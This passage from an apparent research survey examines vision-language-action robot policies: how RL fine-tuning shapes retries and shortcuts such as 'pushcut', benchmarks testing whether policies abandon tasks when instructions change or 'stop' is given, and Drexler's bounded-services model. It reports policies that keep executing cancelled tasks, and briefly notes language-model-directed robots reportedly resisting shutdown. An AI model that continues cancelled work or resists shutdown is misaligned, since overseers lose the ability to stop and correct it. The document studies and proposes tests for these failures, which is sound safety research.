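They suggest that the imitation copy fails in such cases because its demonstrations included none. During practice, the PPO copy moved through more of the workspace and turned its gripper to more angles, while the planner's demonstrations kept to a narrow set of paths. The two copies therefore differed in the situations they had encountered as well as in what they were rewarded for. Demonstrations with deliberate fumbles and recoveries might have closed much of the gap without any reward.

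### SimpleVLA-RL

In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained OpenVLA-OFT on only one demonstration for each LIBERO task, then let it practice with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. There was no reward for grasping. Practice raised the success rate on LIBERO-Long from 17.3 to 91.7 percent, and the average over four LIBERO suites from 48.9 to 96.9 percent. A policy that imitated all 50 demonstrations per task and never practiced averaged 91.0 percent.

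Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes several attempts from the same starting state, eight in this case, and compares them with each other. Attempt $i$, with reward $R_i$, gets the score

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes every motion in the successful attempts more likely and every motion in the failed ones less likely.

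Suppose that in one of the two successes, the robot dropped the cup and grasped it again. The algorithm gives the fumble that dropped the cup as much credit as the second grasp. Their credit diverges only over many attempts, because fumbles also occur in failed episodes. The objective also averages over the length of an episode, so each motion in a long success with a retry gets less weight than a motion in a short, clean one.

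When developers fine-tune language models with RL, they often add a penalty that grows as the model departs from its original version. Li, Zuo and colleagues left this penalty out, partly to give the policy more freedom to explore. When they tested training with the penalty on LIBERO-Long, it worked about as well, so the penalty's absence doesn't explain the improvement.

With one demonstration per task, it would be unusually easy to check whether the policy copied its retries from the fine-tuning data. A ten-task LIBERO suite has only ten fine-tuning demonstrations, which a person could watch in a few minutes. If none contained a second grasp and the trained policy made many, any copied retries would have to come from OpenVLA's earlier pretraining. But Li, Zuo and colleagues report success rates, not retries, and the 91.7 percent could consist almost entirely of clean first attempts.

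They also held out one task at a time and trained on the other nine. On three held-out tasks from LIBERO-Goal, further imitation reduced the success rate to zero, while RL fine-tuning raised it by 5 to 15 percent. On one held-out LIBERO-Spatial task, RL raised it from 43.3 to 71.8 percent. Some of RL's advantage here came from not erasing what the policy could already do.

### Pushing instead of grasping

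Li, Zuo and colleagues also trained on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for robots with two arms. In one task, the robot has to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the arm grasps the can, carries it over and sets it down. After RL fine-tuning, the arm pushed the can to the pot instead. It also pushed an object into place beside another in a similar task. The researchers call this behavior "pushcut", short for "push-driven shortcut".

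The policy could learn to push the can, a behavior called pushcut, because the reward depended only on where the can ended up. None of the task's demonstrations contain pushing, so pushcut is better evidence against pure copying than most of the recoveries in the literature, although the pretraining data might still include pushing.

But the new route doesn't show that the policy can choose between routes. Li, Zuo and colleagues illustrate the pushing with pictures and don't report how often the policy pushes and how often it still grasps. If it now pushes every time, RL has replaced one fixed method with another, and the new one could also be a habit. An experimenter could test this by laying a low ridge between the can and the pot, so that pushing fails and carrying still works. A policy that went back to carrying would have two means to the same end, while one that kept pressing the can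 against the ridge would behave like James's iron filings behind their card.

RL fine-tuning can only reinforce a push that has already happened, perhaps when a clumsy grasp shoved the can into place and earned the reward. The method's failures are consistent with this. Without any fine-tuning demonstrations, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in none of its attempts at five RoboTwin tasks, and it still succeeded in none after RL fine-tuning. In a task that requires picking up two bottles, RL fine-tuning raised the success rate of a policy trained on 100 demonstrations from only 1.2 to 4.3 percent, while a policy trained on 1,000 improved from 29.7 to 68.3 percent.

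GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all attempts fail, because they all score the same. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of eight contains at least one success with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^8$$

Only about 9 percent of groups contain a success when the success rate is 1.2 percent, compared with about 78 percent at 17.3 percent, the starting rate on LIBERO-Long. These figures assume that every starting state is equally hard, which is surely wrong, but the difference is large. The same limit applies to retries, because reward can't reinforce a successful second grasp if the policy never makes one.

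### RECAP and π∗0.6

Physical Intelligence's RECAP method can label a mistake and its repair differently, even within one episode. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues used it in *π∗0.6* to train a VLA policy of the same name on real robots that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso.

RECAP first trains a second network, the value model, to look at the camera images and the instruction and estimate how the rest of the episode will go. Each step costs 1, success costs nothing more, and failure brings a large penalty. For an episode that will succeed, the value is therefore minus the number of steps still needed. The method then checks whether a stretch of $N$ steps went better than expected:

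$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $V(o_t)$ the value model's estimate from the observation at time $t$. This difference is called the advantage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the value model predicts 300 more steps before the cup is on the shelf. Over the next 50 steps the cup slips, and the estimate rises to 380, so the advantage is −50 − 380 + 300 = −130. In the following 50 steps the hand grips the cup again, and the estimate falls to 250, so the advantage is −50 − 250 + 380 = +80. The slip counts as worse than expected and the second grasp as better, whereas SimpleVLA-RL would give both the same score.

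The policy then trains by imitation on all the data, good and bad. Each example includes a text label, "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task and "Advantage: negative" if it doesn't. The policy learns what both kinds of action look like, and in use it always receives the positive label, so it produces the better kind.

RECAP uses its value model only during training. The model estimates the distance to a finished task, so it would be a natural place to look for something like Okasha's internal representation of a goal. The deployed policy runs without it and receives a constant piece of text. It is unknown whether the policy has learned some estimate of progress in its own weights, and its behavior alone wouldn't settle this.

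On the diverse laundry and espresso tasks, adding data from the robot's own work more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Amin and colleagues don't report retries, and their published rates don't separate the effects of fewer mistakes, faster movement and quicker recovery on successes per hour.

RECAP also combines learning from reward with imitating people. For some tasks, a person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong, and the method labels these corrections as positive without using the value model. If π∗0.6 rescues a half-folded box, it may be imitating an operator's correction.

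One experiment excluded such corrections. The researchers laid a T-shirt on the table in a way that often made the earlier policy fold it wrongly, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centered and faced up. After two rounds of training, each with 600 of the robot's own attempts, the policy succeeded 97 percent of the time. However, RECAP selected among things the policy already sometimes did, and the better folds may well have come from its earlier training on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks, plus demonstrations of the target task.

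### Whether reward adds solutions or selects them

*Many Ways to Succeed* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) measures this selection. The study recorded attempts by π0 and π0.5 before, during and after RL fine-tuning in the simulator ManiSkill3. For pairs of attempts from the same starting conditions, it calculated how similar the image sequences were, allowing for differences in speed.

RL made the policies' attempts more similar overall, but their successful attempts became more varied. During training, π0's success rate rose from 41 to 75 percent and π0.5's from 52 to 77 percent.

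They then gave π0 up to 256 attempts at each of 32 starting configurations. The RL-trained version was much more likely to succeed at least once in a few attempts, but the imitation-trained version nearly caught up when given many. Evidently, the imitation-trained version could already produce most of the solutions, though it rarely did.

For retries, this would mean that an imitation-trained policy occasionally makes a good second grasp and that RL makes it do so regularly. The data fit that account but don't test it. As the success rate rises, attempts that used to end with a dropped cup may now end with a recovery, which looks different from a clean success. Some of the growing variety could therefore be retries, but the analysis doesn't separate them from different first approaches.

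The measure of how many solutions a policy covers is also limited, because its reference set contains only the successes that the imitation-trained policy produced in its 256 attempts. Solutions that this policy never found, possibly including pushcut, can't add to the score. The finding that RL draws on existing solutions therefore comes partly from this restriction.

Li, Liu and colleagues went on to reward variety directly. Their method, DRIVE, gives a bonus only to successful attempts that differ from the others made from the same start. In simulations under conditions outside the training range, DRIVE raised π0's average success from 48.1 percent with ordinary RL fine-tuning to 53.4 percent, and π0.5's from 71.1 to 73.1 percent.

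On a real two-armed robot, the gain was larger, from 64.1 to 73.3 percent. With 120 trials per method, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +21 points, so the gain may be due to chance. The robot only had to ring a bell or press a stapler while distracting objects, the background or the lighting changed. None of these changes blocks a route, so the trials don't show whether a policy with several solutions switches to another when its first one stops working.

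Variety is also harder to interpret after such training. DRIVE rewards a policy for taking different routes whether or not it needs to, so different routes to the same shelf are weaker evidence that the policy has a fixed goal and flexible means of reaching it.

### Why better training can mean fewer retries

Reward doesn't always favor retrying. In *VLA-RL*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA with PPO on 40 LIBERO tasks and report a 4.5 percent improvement over the strongest fine-tuned comparison policy. Their objective discounts later rewards. If the discount factor were 0.99, success after 100 steps would be worth 0.37, but a policy that dropped the cup and needed another 60 steps would get 0.20, a loss of almost half. RECAP's penalty for each step also lowers the reward for succeeding after a retry.

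Because avoiding a drop yields more reward than recovering from one, RL fine-tuning can reduce the number of retries even as it makes the policy more likely to retry after a miss. Suppose that in 100 episodes an imitation-trained policy misses 40 first grasps and retries after 10 of them. After RL fine-tuning, it misses 10 and retries after 8. The number of retries falls from 10 to 8, but the rate per miss rises from 25 to 80 percent.

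Average episode length is ambiguous for the same reason. If episodes get shorter during RL fine-tuning, the policy may have stopped fumbling, started moving faster or become quicker to recover. To compare persistence, researchers should start both policies from the same set of failures, as LIBERO-Recover does.

VLA-RL also rewards more than the outcome. Lu and colleagues trained a separate model to recognize progress, using successful runs by experts and by earlier policies. They divided these runs wherever the gripper opened or closed markedly, then gave credit to motions that led up to moments when the hand almost stopped. This is meant to provide feedback before the end of a long task, but it also makes the reward favor the demonstrators' method. A policy that pushed a can into place without grasping it would presumably earn less of this credit, so pushcut seems less likely to emerge with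 this reward than with a plain reward of 0 or 1.

At the other end of the range, RaC and RePO-VLA teach recovery directly by training policies on demonstrated or labeled corrections. Amin and colleagues count RaC among the methods that learn from human interventions while a robot works. RECAP also learns partly from such interventions. In LIBERO-Recover, training on demonstrated recoveries raised recovery rates a little but hardly changed success in ordinary episodes.

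A policy can therefore learn to retry well from human demonstrations or from being rewarded when retries succeed, and some methods use both. RL has a clearer advantage when the demonstrations contain no failures, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment. None of the comparisons described here is between RL and training on an equal amount of demonstrated recovery.

### Retries that someone happened to notice

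Reports from outside controlled tests are often more striking than these success rates. One entrant on BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of simulated household activities, reported that its policy retried in ways that the demonstrations hadn't shown. The report gives no count of these retries, and the entry scored 1.78 percent overall. *FineART* includes a table of observed behaviors, with a warning that it doesn't show how often they occur.

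Such observations are useful for deciding what to test. A single case is enough to show that a behavior can happen. The claim that nobody demonstrated the behavior is much harder to support, because it covers the whole training set.

People who steer robots by remote control miss grasps too, and their second attempts often stay in the training data. Watching a sample of the demonstrations isn't enough to rule this out. Suppose a developer has 10,000 demonstrations, watches 300 chosen at random and finds no retries. At the 95 percent confidence level, the share of demonstrations with a retry could still be as high as 1 percent, which would leave the policy up to 100 examples to copy.

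A program could instead search the entire set and flag every demonstration in which the gripper closes near an object, fails to lift it and closes near the same object again. A person would watch only the flagged ones. The search should include the pretraining data, which may come from other robots and other tasks, but for many published policies outsiders can't access all of it. Even a complete search can't rule out the fresh-start explanation, because that explanation doesn't require a retry in the data.

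The second thing missing is a base rate, meaning how often the policy retries when it has the chance. The overall score was 1.78 percent, so failures must have been very common, and each was a chance for something that looks like a retry. If an arm that is merely wavering closes on the object again after one in every 200 failures, then 1,000 failures will produce about five apparent retries. An observer who remembers only those five will overestimate how often the policy retries.

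Selection makes this worse because people are more likely to save a clip of the robot picking the cup up again than one of it sitting idle until time runs out. To correct for this, a team could define failures and retries beforehand, then have someone code every recording, or a random sample, without knowing which training method produced each one. In the SO-101 experiment, Yu and Qiu did report the number of opportunities for recovery along with the recoveries, but the rates still depended heavily on which failures they counted.

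### Whether the behavior reveals its cause

A single retry is weak evidence of how a policy was trained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy trained on demonstrated recoveries tries again after 60 percent of ordinary misses, and an RL-trained policy without such demonstrations after 80 percent. Seeing one retry then multiplies the odds in favor of RL by only 80/60, or about 1.3.

An unusual failure is more informative. If the cup lands upside down against a wall, the first policy might recover in 5 percent of cases and the second in 50 percent, so one recovery would multiply the odds in favor of the second policy by ten. But the experimenter has to know that no demonstration contains an upside-down cup by a wall. The video of the recovery doesn't show that, so identifying the cause also requires a record of the training.

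The surest way to get such a record is to control the training. An experimenter could start from one set of demonstrations, remove every retry, and train four copies of a policy:

| Copy | Training | Most likely source of its retries |
|---|---|---|
| A | Demonstrations without retries | Treating the failure as a fresh start |
| B | The same, plus demonstrated retries | Copying, to the extent that it retries more than A |
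| C | The same as A, then RL fine-tuning | Practice with reward, to the extent that it retries more than A |
| D | The same as A, plus imitation of C's successful episodes | A wider range of situations in the training data |

*A proposed comparison. All four copies face the same saved failures.*

The comparison between C and D addresses the gap in Liu and colleagues' experiment. If D retries as well as C, a policy can acquire the behavior by copying a record of successful practice, without being trained on the reward itself. If C does better, something else in the practice mattered, such as what it learned from its failures. Pretraining complicates these comparisons because copy A's pretraining data may have included retries. A small policy trained from scratch would avoid this problem, but the results would be less informative about large policies.

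Even if copy C clearly won, the experimenter would learn only which training produced the retry. To find out whether copy C retries out of habit, the experimenter would still have to take the cup away in half the trials, as in the worked example for MEG.

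## Tests of whether a policy drops a task when told to

When a robot tries a second time to grasp a cup, removing the cup shows whether the second grasp depends on the cup, and cancelling the task shows whether it depends on the instruction. A user wants the robot to pick the cup up again after it slips, but to leave it alone after being told "never mind". One policy can do both, because the instruction to pick it up still applies after a slip but not after a cancellation.

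A high recovery rate doesn't show whether a policy will drop a task when told to. When someone moved a block back and PRTS moved it again, PRTS was correct because the instruction still applied. If the person had cancelled the task first, the same motion would have been a failure. To interpret persistence, experimenters also need to test whether the same policy stops when the task is cancelled.

### Changed instructions and physical disturbances

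*Imagining Recovery*, from August 2026, tests both. Its first benchmark, LangSwitch, uses a simulated arm at a table with colored cubes and two bins. The arm starts one task, and then the instruction changes in one of three ways:

| Kind of change | What the new instruction asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Re-grounding | The same skill with a different object | Pick up another cube |
| Re-skilling | A different skill | Push another cube instead of picking one up |
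| Conflict | A result that the first task works against | Pull back the cube that the robot was pushing away |

The change comes at 30 percent (shallow), 55 percent (mid) or 75 percent (deep) of the shortest time in which the policy completes the first task. Each of the nine task pairs has 100 episodes per timing.

The second benchmark leaves the instruction unchanged and introduces a disturbance while a different simulated arm performs the ten long tasks of LIBERO-10. A jolt knocks the arm off course, the gripper opens and drops its object, the target moves 12 centimeters, or the target tips over. The benchmark runs 200 episodes for each combination of disturbance and timing.

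| Change or disturbance | Shallow | Mid | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-grounding | 50.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Re-skilling | 76.0 | 23.7 | 55.3 |
| Conflict | 52.3 | 33.3 | 28.7 |
| **All instruction changes** | 59.6 | 19.0 | 28.0 |
| Arm knocked | 35.0 | 29.5 | 46.5 |
| Object dropped | 66.0 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Target moved | 51.0 | 43.5 | 37.0 |
| Target tipped over | 30.5 | 25.0 | 28.5 |
| **All disturbances** | 45.6 | 41.0 | 43.8 |

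*Success rate of π0.5 in percent, calculated from the detailed results in* Imagining Recovery*. After an instruction change, only the new task counts.*

*Imagining Recovery* concludes that unaided policies are sensitive to when an instruction changes but hardly to when a physical disturbance occurs. Its explanation is that a policy in the middle of a task often locks onto the object it is handling, whereas a physical disturbance spoils the demonstrated approach at any stage.

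The contrast is large for π0.5 but smaller for the other two policies, which fail most instruction changes even at the shallow point. π0's success rate goes from 24.7 percent to 13.0 and then 17.2 percent, and GR00T N1.7's from 23.9 percent to about 16 percent at both later points. The flat average for disturbances combines opposite trends, as π0.5 handles late jolts better than early ones but late moves of the target worse. The target moves or tips over only before the hand touches it, while a deep instruction change can come when the robot is already holding a cube, which may account for much of the difference.

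One pair of tasks suggests that commitment to the first task doesn't simply grow with time. When the instruction changed from stacking cubes to picking one up, π0.5 succeeded in 98 percent of episodes at the shallow point, none at the mid point and 99 percent at the deep point. It probably failed at the mid point because the arm was carrying a cube, whereas its gripper was empty at the other two points.

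The paper's recovery method, Counterfactual Realignment (CoRe), leaves the policy's weights unchanged. When activity in the action head looks unusual, CoRe searches the recorded episode for the point where the old and new instructions begin to require different motions. From that point, it runs the policy on artificial camera images to predict how the policy would approach the new target. A planner then puts back any relevant objects, moves the real arm to a pose just short of contact and returns control to the policy. If the instruction hasn't changed, CoRe does the same for the original task.

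With CoRe, π0.5's average success rose from 35.5 to 92.7 percent after instruction changes and from 43.5 to 88.2 percent after disturbances. The second gain is somewhat overstated because software put the objects back directly, and allowing for grasps that the arm would have missed lowers the result to 81.9 percent. On a real arm, π0.5 alone succeeded in 6 of 20 episodes with re-grounding and 1 of 20 with each of the other two kinds of change. With CoRe, it succeeded in 18 of 20 episodes with each of the three kinds.

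The same system can therefore recover well and also drop a task when told to. π0.5 already had the skill for the new tasks, but it needed to start them from a suitable pose. But LangSwitch always gives the robot another task, so it doesn't test whether the robot can stop when there is nothing else to do.

### What keeps the old task going

*DeRail* (2026) changed the instruction in LIBERO-Goal after 10 to 25 steps, or about 0.5 to 1.25 seconds. π0.5 completed the new task in 90.0 percent of episodes when the change came at 10 steps and 34.4 percent when it came at 25. OpenVLA-OFT's completion rate fell from 41.1 to 12.2 percent. The experimenters discarded the rest of the action chunk and any stored context when they changed the instruction, so leftover actions from the old task can't explain the decline.

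In a second test, built on the CALVIN simulator, the policy never received the first instruction. Each episode began with the arm already partway toward, say, a red block, and the only instruction was to lift the blue one. π0.5 succeeded in 23.3 percent of episodes when the arm started early in its path, 5.8 percent when it started in the middle and 0.8 percent when it started late. Whatever drew the arm off course must therefore have come from the current scene and the arm's position in it, even though the robot might have looked as if it was refusing to give up the red block.

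The arm often failed to finish any task. In a related test with 960 episodes per policy, π0 completed a wrong task in 17.0 percent of its failures. Fast-WAM, a policy that also learns to predict video, did so in 1.3 percent of its failures. The wrong task wasn't necessarily the one the arm had begun.

Another experiment in *DeRail* suggests that the policy acts out of habit. OpenVLA-OFT was told to "remain still" with the arm already partway toward a bowl, and it lifted the bowl in all 20 trials. It still lifted the bowl in 17 of 20 trials when everything in the images except the robot and the bowl was masked, although it could no longer see the plate where the bowl belonged. When the arm started 5 centimeters above its usual starting pose, with unmasked images, it never lifted the bowl and always ended up near the demonstrated paths to the stove.

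The arm's position seems to have determined which familiar movement the policy made. If the policy had been pursuing "bowl on the plate" despite the instruction, it should have gone for the bowl from both poses, but it did not. However, the raised pose was unusual and may have disrupted the policy's behavior in other ways.

A robot that is already holding an object also has to do something with it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchVLA*, trained a policy to put the object back first by playing parts of the demonstrations in reverse whenever the instruction didn't match and the gripper was in contact with an object. The policy also receives the previous instruction as an input, which gives it a small memory.

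| Policy | No change | Before contact | During contact | After the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 92.3 | 40.7 | 8.3 | 10.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0 | 40.6 | 11.1 | 13.0 |
| SwitchVLA | 93.0 | 93.5 | 50.9 | 68.7 |

*Success rates in percent on LIBERO-Goal, by when the instruction changed, from Li and colleagues.*

Li and colleagues counted a change of task as successful only if the robot also dealt with the first task in the expected way. A robot that dropped the first object and then completed the second task would have failed. The low success rates for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT may therefore partly reflect cases where the policy abandoned the first task but mishandled the object.

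### "Stop" and impossible instructions

To test stopping directly, *DeRail* added 100 examples of holding still on the instruction "remain still" to OpenVLA-OFT's training data, then gave the retrained policy that instruction 5 to 25 steps into ordinary tasks. During the next second, the hand traveled 7.9 centimeters on average. After five seconds, it had traveled 41.3 centimeters and was 23.2 centimeters from where it had been when the instruction came. In all 50 runs, it ended more than 10 centimeters from that position.

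In this test, the instruction never comes before the arm starts moving, so the test doesn't show whether the policy had learned to hold still anywhere. The gripper was open in all the added examples, so none showed the robot holding an object.

More suitable training helps, but a retrained policy can still finish a prohibited task that is already under way. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained OpenVLA-OFT to give up one particular task permanently. They let the original policy begin that task, then handed control to the retrained policy partway through. Some retrained policies didn't turn on a stove when they started from the beginning but did so in every episode when they took over midway. Policies retrained with RMU, a method that disrupts the network's internal response to the prohibited task, still finished such tasks in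 50.6 percent of takeovers.

The paper's own method, SAFI, trains the policy to keep the arm still and the gripper unchanged at every stage of the prohibited task. The trained policy finished the task in only 1.3 percent of takeovers. In the two suites where the robot was holding an object, the object had moved only 3.1 centimeters on average by the end. The instruction remains the same throughout and the policy has learned never to carry it out, so it isn't responding to being told to stop. The result does show that such a policy can stop halfway through a task if its training covers those situations.

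Liu and colleagues also show that an unfinished task isn't enough evidence that a policy stopped safely. They tested a policy trained with GradDiff, a method that makes the policy worse at the prohibited tasks while training it on the others. It finished only 11.7 percent of the prohibited tasks, but 27.5 percent of its episodes involved a physical incident such as a dropped object, compared with 12.1 percent for the original policy. Liu and colleagues used only tasks in which freezing was safe, whereas a robot holding something unstable may need to put it down before stopping.

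Some instructions call for no movement even though they don't say "stop". Jang and colleagues told two versions of GR00T N1.7 to do impossible things with real objects, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red". Neither version ever held still, and one completed one of the scene's ordinary tasks in 61 percent of episodes, while the other did so in 73 percent. Putting "if no task is given do not move" before an empty or meaningless instruction didn't keep any of six policies still, and it made three of them complete more unwanted tasks.

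*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) classifies instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out, including requests for something that is already the case. This suggests a simple test of behavior after completion. An experimenter could start with the cup on the shelf, ask the robot to put it there, and see whether the arm leaves it alone. Existing experiments mostly avoid this situation. Standard LIBERO episodes end at success, and LangSwitch discards episodes in which the new goal is already met. Liu and colleagues keep recording after completion in some of their tests, but they count physical incidents rather than new attempts at the task.

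### Deaf to language or attached to the task

A robot that continues its task after being told to stop may not respond to language at all. Lian and colleagues found that a policy can do well on some benchmarks without any instructions. Such a policy would also ignore "stop", so continuing the task wouldn't be evidence that it is goal-directed.

*ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) addresses a related problem by pairing each instruction that conflicts with the scene with a matching task that doesn't. It counts a policy as refusing only if the policy can do the matching task and suppresses the behavior associated with the original task when there is a conflict. A stop test also needs a control showing that the policy obeys other changes of instruction.

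Checking that a policy follows instructions at the start of an episode isn't a sufficient control. The two GR00T policies that moved when told to "eat the cream cheese" were the same two that reliably switched to a different task when asked, so their instructions determined which task they did but not whether they did one. In LangSwitch, π0.5 followed 98 percent of picking instructions given at the start of an episode but failed all 200 mid and deep changes from one cube to another.

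*DeRail* examines where instructions lose much of their influence inside π0.5. The researchers gave the policy four instructions with the same image, once while the hand was approaching a bottle and once when it was close, and measured how much the policy's internal activity differed between instructions. In the language part of the network, the difference near the bottle was still about 95 percent of its size during the approach. In the final step of the action head, it was only 19 percent. The network still distinguished the instructions near the bottle, but this had little effect on the motion.

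Even this weak effect can be useful. In the simpler version of *DeRail*'s correction method, the policy predicts one motion for the new instruction and one for the old, and the robot exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{new}} + 0.6\,(a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}})$$

In the middle range of the CALVIN test, this correction raised π0's success from 6.7 to 35.4 percent without further training. If a policy ignored language entirely, it would predict the same motion for both instructions, and the correction would have no effect.

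Four short tests could help separate the possible reasons for carrying on:

| Test | Deaf to language | Doesn't know "stop" | Current scene overrides the instruction | Attached to the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task at the start | Ignores it | Does it | Does it | Does it |
| "Stop" at the start | Moves | Moves | Holds still | Holds still |
| New task midway | Ignores it | Does it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
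| "Stop" midway, in a saved state where nobody gave the old instruction | Moves | Moves | Moves | Holds still |

*Predicted behavior in a proposed set of tests, assuming that the policy has the skill for each task.*

Attachment in the last column requires something that carries the old instruction forward, such as a memory or a separate planner. A policy without memory can't be attached in this sense, but the scene could still make it pursue a goal that the user can't cancel. To distinguish pursuit of a goal from a habit, the experimenter could move the cup or block the path after saying "stop" and see whether the arm adapts.

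### Measuring release

Time to stop can be measured from the new instruction until the hand comes to rest and stays there. The experimenter must choose how much drift still counts as rest. Jang and colleagues counted an arm as not having started if it completed nothing, touched nothing and stayed within 5 centimeters of its starting position. Of their three policies trained to hold still, one met this standard in 87.5 to 100 percent of episodes, depending on the input, and another in only 1 to 57 percent. Both almost always avoided touching anything.

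Part of the delay comes from action chunking, since the policy reads a new instruction only when it predicts the next chunk. Experimenters should measure this part separately, because software could remove it by discarding the rest of the current chunk, as *DeRail* did.

To measure actions still taken toward the old goal, the experimenter can run the policy twice from each of many saved states, once with the old instruction and once with "stop". A release score is then

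$$L = 1 - \frac{c_{\text{stop}}}{c_{\text{keep}}}$$

where $c_{\text{keep}}$ is the share of episodes in which the policy finishes the old task under the old instruction, and $c_{\text{stop}}$ is the share in which it finishes after "stop". As an invented example, a policy that finishes 90 percent of the time under the old instruction and 45 percent after "stop" scores 0.5. A policy that ignores language scores about 0. Since a robot can stop short of finishing and still do harm, the experimenter should also record how far the hand moves toward the old target and whether anything falls.

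The third measure is whether the policy returns to the old task later. The experimenter cancels the cup task, gives the robot another job, and keeps recording after that job is done. If the arm goes back to the cup, the experimenter has to compare how often this happens with how often the arm goes to the cup from the same final scene when nobody has mentioned it. Only a higher rate after the cancelled instruction would suggest that the policy had kept the old task. None of the experiments described here measures this.

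### Stops that act outside the policy

A robot can also stop regardless of what its policy outputs. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots (revised in 2025), requires both an emergency stop and a protective stop. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a button, while safety equipment can trigger a protective stop, for example when someone enters a guarded area. Both act through the robot's safety controls rather than the policy's inputs, so they don't depend on how the policy responds to "stop".

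A simpler software lock can block all motion when there is no instruction. This would prevent the movement that Jang and colleagues saw after empty instructions, but not the movement after impossible ones. They tested a gate that holds the arm still if the policy's first motions are nearly the same as they would be without an instruction. It worked for five of six policies, but with π0.5 it wrongly blocked 22 percent of valid instructions and let through 34 percent of nonsense ones. The gate checks only the start of an episode, so it can't respond to a later cancellation.

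In *VITA-E* (2025), a vision-language model decides whether to stop the robot and can issue a halt command. The model was trained on recorded movements with "Stop!" inserted at random points. If the robot stops, the model has recognized the request, but the policy that produces the motions might have continued without the halt command. Robots directed by language models have also reportedly resisted shutdown, but those systems aren't manipulation policies.

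External stops are necessary whatever the release tests show, because they protect people even when the policy doesn't drop the task. But they don't remove the policy's tendency to continue. If someone restarts the robot with the old instruction, the next image shows a cup halfway to the shelf, and the policy will probably continue the task.

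## The robustness users want and the goal pursuit that service designs avoid

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes AI systems whose tasks have limits from the start, whereas a stop button limits a robot only when someone presses it. The report argues against the assumption that very capable AI must be a single agent with its own long-term goals. In its model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), separate systems perform tasks for clients and together cover whatever people want done, including developing new services.

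Drexler writes that services typically "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A definition on the forum LessWrong contrasts this with an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period. One of Drexler's main examples is a translation system, which receives a text, returns a translation and has nothing left to do. A robot's equivalent might be to put a particular cup on a particular shelf within one minute, using only one arm and the free space on the table.

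Specifying a narrow result doesn't limit the means of reaching it. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Likewise, the goal "cup on the shelf" doesn't rule out sweeping everything else off the shelf to make room. Drexler therefore wants the objective to penalize resource use and side effects that people care about. He argues that stronger optimization then makes a system safer because it removes wasteful and harmful behavior.

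The time limit addresses a different worry, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that agents with a wide range of final goals would have reason to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Drexler accepts this for goals that concern the indefinite future, but replies that doing so for a task that ends in a minute would only waste resources.

A retry fits within these limits. Rohin Shah writes in his summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), that "Episodic RL agents also count as services." If a robot drops the cup and picks it up again within the same episode, it is still delivering the same result in the allotted time. Drexler also points out that reward shapes a policy only during training, so RL fine-tuning doesn't by itself produce a robot that seeks reward.

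### Objections to the services model

Richard Ngo had discussed the model with Drexler several times. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he wrote that he considered the ideas important but was skeptical of many of the conclusions.

Some critics found the distinction between services and agents too vague, since one can describe any behavior as maximizing some utility function. MEG has the same problem when it scores a policy on the policy's own actions. Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between agents and non-agents, but he thinks that describing a system as a utility maximizer reveals little about its risk. A system that does nothing satisfies the usual conditions for rational choice, and so does one that acts only once. Asking what a robot's objective covers and when it ends is more useful.

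Another objection is that the more powerful a service becomes, the harder it is to make sure it is safe on its own. Drexler replies that optimizing a system for a task removes abilities the task doesn't need, because they use resources. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, and an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle.

VLA policies don't fit this reply well, because their developers build on broadly trained vision-language models instead of training a narrow system for each task. Drexler anticipated that services could have broad knowledge, and he argued that open-ended learning can produce skills for bounded tasks. But such a policy has many abilities that any one task doesn't need, so the limits on it have to come from its instruction, its training objective or the software around it.

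Drexler agrees that services that are safe on their own might develop unintended, agent-like behavior when coupled, and he calls for research on how to avoid it. He also expects that people may deliberately build agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. In a later reply, *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, he describes his proposal as "additive rather than subtractive": it adds options without dismissing concerns about agents. He writes there that dangerous agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

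These replies make the services model more of a design standard than a prediction. Testers can check whether a household robot stays within the limits of its job without deciding whether it is an agent.

### Five cases with the same cup

Persistence can be exactly what the user wants or a breach of the task's limits:

| What the robot does | What the user wants | Bound at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Grasps the cup again after dropping it | Another attempt | None, while time remains |
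| Makes a hundredth attempt | An earlier stop and a report of the failure | Time, and resources such as wear on the arm |
| Moves someone's belongings to reach the cup | Fine for a sponge, but a question first for a laptop or a full glass | Resources and side effects |
| Returns the cup to the shelf after a person has taken it off | Usually to leave it alone until asked again | Result, which the robot has already delivered |
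| Continues after the user has cancelled the task | A safe stop, which may include putting the cup down | Result, which the user no longer wants |

*A comparison using Drexler's three bounds and his proposed costs for side effects.*

LIBERO's success predicate, which checks only the state of the scene, doesn't distinguish these cases.

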